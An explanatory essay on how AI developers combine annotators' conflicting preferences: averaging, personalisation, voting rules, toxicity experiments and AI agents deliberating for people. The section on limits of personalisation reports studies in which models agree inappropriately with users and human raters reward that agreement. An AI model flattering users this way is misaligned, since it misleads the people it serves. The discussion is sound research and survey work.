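Averaging reduces the effect of labellers' random mistakes. If five annotators each mislabel 20% of yes/no items at random, their majority is wrong on only about 6%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what voting theory implies for AI training, says that methods that treat disagreement as noise have worked well where people largely agree. The case for averaging gets weaker as mistakes account for less of the disagreement.

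Averaging also needs no data about the user. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, list profiling among the risks of fitting a chatbot to each person. Even five or ten labels carry this risk if they concern topics such as religion. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) suggests protecting privacy by training on people's preferences without collecting them in one place and by adding noise that hides any one person's data. It says personalising well under these safeguards remains difficult.

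Some decisions need one rule for everyone. When a platform removes a post, people who found it harmless can't see it either. Kirk and colleagues accept that some limits should bind all users. But the shared rule doesn't have to be the average of labellers' views. It could be a written standard that annotators apply whatever their own views. Most remaining disagreement should then be error, so averaging is appropriate. Kirk and colleagues object when companies use such guidelines to settle matters of taste. Some moderation doesn't need a shared rule, since a platform can hide a post from one user and show it to another.

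### Limits on personalisation

The remaining argument for averaging is that fitting a model to each user can do harm. A person who believes a false claim may prefer replies that endorse it. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalised chatbots could reinforce people's biases and divide societies, and *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility that each user could end up in an echo chamber.

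*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on messages written for invented users and designed to elicit agreement. The study counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A past conversation with a different invented user also raised it, so some of the effect did not depend on matching the right person. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that systems that extract and store memories about users increase inappropriate agreement more than plain chat history does.

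*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Personalisation did not significantly change how often eight of nine models agreed with a user's wrong answer to an exam question, though it did increase emotional validation in open-ended conversations. The two studies' results may differ because Bhattacharjee and colleagues also included moral claims and people's opinions of themselves. Neither study reweighted an ensemble, so a method that learns directly from a user's choices could flatter that user more or less than a profile in the prompt does.

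Averaging doesn't rule out flattery either, because the average labeller can reward it, depending on who the annotators are and what the developer asks them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in three sets of human preferences that people favoured the more agreeable reply slightly more often than the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, the gap was 9 percentage points overall and 23 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries, the gap for such claims was −2 points.

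Kirk and colleagues propose three layers of limits. Laws set restrictions that nobody can switch off, the company adds its own, and users decide the rest. With an ensemble, a developer could apply the first two layers by removing members that give dangerous help, and then reweight the others for each user. This would keep harmless members that most annotators disagree with.

### Objections to averaging

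A common objection to targeting the average labeller is that minorities are outvoted. Suppose that on each item, 30 of 100 people disagree with the majority. If the dissenters are a different random 30 each time, everyone is outvoted on about 30% of items. If they are always the same 30 people, they are outvoted on every item and nobody else ever is. Average agreement with the majority is 70% in both cases, so a developer who looks only at that figure would miss the difference.

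The best defence of targeting the average labeller is that a single decision has to disappoint somebody, and disappointing 30 people is better than disappointing 70. This is convincing for one decision but much less so for thousands that always go against the same people. It also doesn't apply when the system could give different people different answers.

Averaging votes also loses the strength of people's preferences, as with the students who would benefit from hearing about the Pell Grant. Equal votes can protect people from those who exaggerate, and strength is hard to compare because one person's "strongly prefer" may be another's "slightly prefer". Strength should therefore be measured carefully, but these problems don't justify assuming that everyone cares equally. Halpern and colleagues point out that the time people take to choose can carry some information about strength, and it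 may be harder to exaggerate than a rating.

A compromise may suit nobody. Pooled reward models roughly follow the Borda count, and Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that this method can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. But a bland option can still be worth choosing. In their example, one reply is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both replies have the same total value, but the first leaves nobody with only 1.

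The average also depends on who the labellers are. Kirk and colleagues use the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for training that relies on a small group of annotators, typically fewer than 100 and mostly in the US. In one dataset, five contractors supplied half the labels. Defenders of averaging can fairly reply that this calls for better recruitment, but the other three objections would apply even to a perfectly representative sample.

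### Five ways of handling disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how different ways of handling conflicting ratings affect a trained model. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities.

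The experiment on disagreement used only the 5,475 toxicity ratings, in which about three raters scored each of 1,761 replies on a five-point scale. The researchers prepared these ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' new replies from 0 to 1. The table shows the average reduction in toxicity compared with the same models before this training.

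| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them and round | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Pick one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Training on every rating, which Ali and colleagues describe as preserving disagreement, still pulls the model towards the average labeller because the model's input doesn't identify who gave each rating. That is probably why explicit averaging did nearly as well, despite the rounding and having only a third as many ratings to learn from.

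Majority voting discards more than averaging does. If three people rate a reply's toxicity 1, 1 and 4, the majority's rating is 1 and the average is 2, so only the average reflects the third person's concern. If the ratings are 1, 3 and 4, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Ties must have been common with about three raters and five options, which would explain why majority voting did little better than picking one person's rating.

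The result for full consensus is hard to interpret because this version kept only the roughly 15% of replies on which people agreed. The models may have learned little because the dataset was small, not because it left out minority views.

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive approaches make models safer. Their experiment supports keeping or averaging all the ratings if the aim is lower toxicity, but it doesn't test whether a model matches individuals. Each trained model gives everyone the same replies, and GPT-4o-mini judged them by one definition of toxicity, with less always counted as better. If a participant liked blunt replies and the model stopped giving them, its score would improve but it would match that person less well. Participants did apply different standards. For example, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. But five replies per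 person were too few to train and test personal models.

### Equal weighting is also a voting rule

Giving everyone equal weight doesn't settle how to combine their views. Halpern and colleagues point out that a seemingly technical step can change the voting rule. If a developer replaces the votes on each pair of replies with the majority's choice before training, the reward model no longer follows the Borda count. Under ideal conditions, it follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat head to head.

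Suppose ten people could receive a short, a medium or a long reply, and we know how much each person values each one:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to each of six people | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Value to each of the other four | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Head-to-head wins | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Geometric mean of the values | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Lowest value | 1 | 3 | 1 |

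The Copeland rule selects the short reply, which is the majority's favourite. Maximising the average value selects the long reply, because four people value it highly. The geometric mean ranks replies in the same order as Nash welfare, the product of everyone's values. It selects the medium reply, as does a rule that protects whoever is worst off. All these rules treat the ten people equally, yet they select three different replies.

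A developer with only comparisons can't fill in the first two rows of this table. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each annotator isn't enough to tell which of two replies has the higher Nash welfare. Two comparisons per person can be enough under certain assumptions, which is another reason to record who gave each label.

A *maximal lottery* chooses replies at random, with probabilities such that no other way of choosing would win a majority against it on average. If three replies beat one another in a circle by equal margins, each gets a third of the probability. Halpern and colleagues report that, when each annotator supplies one anonymous comparison, no method has a better worst-case guarantee for average value than this lottery. But if one reply beats every other head to head, the lottery always chooses it, so when people split 70/30 between two replies, it never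 chooses the minority's.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, put several of these priorities into one formula. They consider a developer who can afford human labels for some comparisons and uses AI-generated labels for the rest. If U_i measures how accurately the labels represent person i, the developer maximises

sum over people i of w_i × (U_i + ε)^ρ / ρ

where w_i is the person's weight and ε is a small positive number. (When ρ is 0, a logarithm replaces the power.) With equal weights and ρ = 1, this is the same as maximising average accuracy. Lower values of ρ give priority to people whose labels are less accurate. In one of the settings that Ding and colleagues test, ρ is −5 and ε is 0.5. A small improvement for someone at 0.7 then counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9. A very negative ρ puts the worst-served person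 first. The weights can also favour a chosen group, such as students who want a tutor to ask guiding questions.

Maximising average accuracy can fail a group even when the budget could meet every group's needs. Suppose two equally large groups both start at 60% accuracy. Group 1 needs 90%, and group 2 needs only 60%. The budget could raise either group 1 to 90% or group 2 to 95%. Maximising the average means spending it on group 2, although spending it on group 1 would satisfy both. Whenever a budget can meet every group's minimum, some set of weights on the groups leads to an allocation that does so, but someone still has to decide what the minimums are.

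Real reward models may not follow any of these voting rules exactly. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with limited features can score reply B above reply A even if every annotator prefers A. No standard voting rule would rank B above A in that case. The reward model can do so because it has to fit all comparisons with the same few parameters, and the other comparisons can outweigh the unanimous one.

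### Combining views by discussion

Voting rules take people's preferences as given, whereas discussion can change them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could take part in discussions on people's behalf. In their main experiment, 746 people in the US helped to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance. Each person tried three processes:

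| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An AI agent interviewed the person and then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

People rated the agents' process about as fair as taking part directly, and both as fairer than the single AI. These ratings measure what people thought of each process, not whether it produced a better policy. The direct discussion also included no other humans. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans.

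In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's final budget matched the one its person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 among four priorities and the group gives each priority 25%, the match is 80%. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or were built on certain language models also had more influence.

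People who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, could therefore have more influence than others. In the main experiment, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but haven't tested this.

Averaging the budgets directly would give everyone the same formal weight, but people could manipulate the average too. Suppose four people want to spend 10% on one priority and a fifth wants 40%. The average is 16%, but it rises to 28% if the fifth person claims to want 100%. The median would stay at 10%, but the medians for several priorities may not add up to 100%.

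Discussion can also hide disagreement. Anthis and colleagues first asked agents to write policy statements in ordinary language, and every discussion reached agreement at the earliest point the rules allowed. The researchers switched to budgets because spending more on one priority means spending less on another.

### Choosing a target

An average is easiest to defend when most disagreement comes from mistakes, or when one decision has to apply to everyone. It is also a sensible default for an unknown user. Ali and colleagues cite Kraus and Kroll (2025), who argue for preserving disagreement in tasks that involve personal values. When a shared decision involves values, the annotators should resemble the people it affects, and the developer should check whether decisions keep going against the same people. If they do, a rule that guarantees each group a minimum is easier to justify than a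 plain average.

Choosing or reweighting members for one person makes sense when the result mainly affects that person and the preference is harmless, such as how long a reply about necklaces should be. The person should agree to the use of their data, and their labels should predict their other choices better than the average does. That last condition matters most for people with unusual views, whose choices current methods predict less well. Personalisation shouldn't change the answer to a factual question, though someone who doubts that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures might want a different explanation.

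Giving a range of answers works well for questions with several reasonable positions, such as whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and it shows people views they don't share. It works poorly when the system has to act or when the additional answers are false or dangerous.
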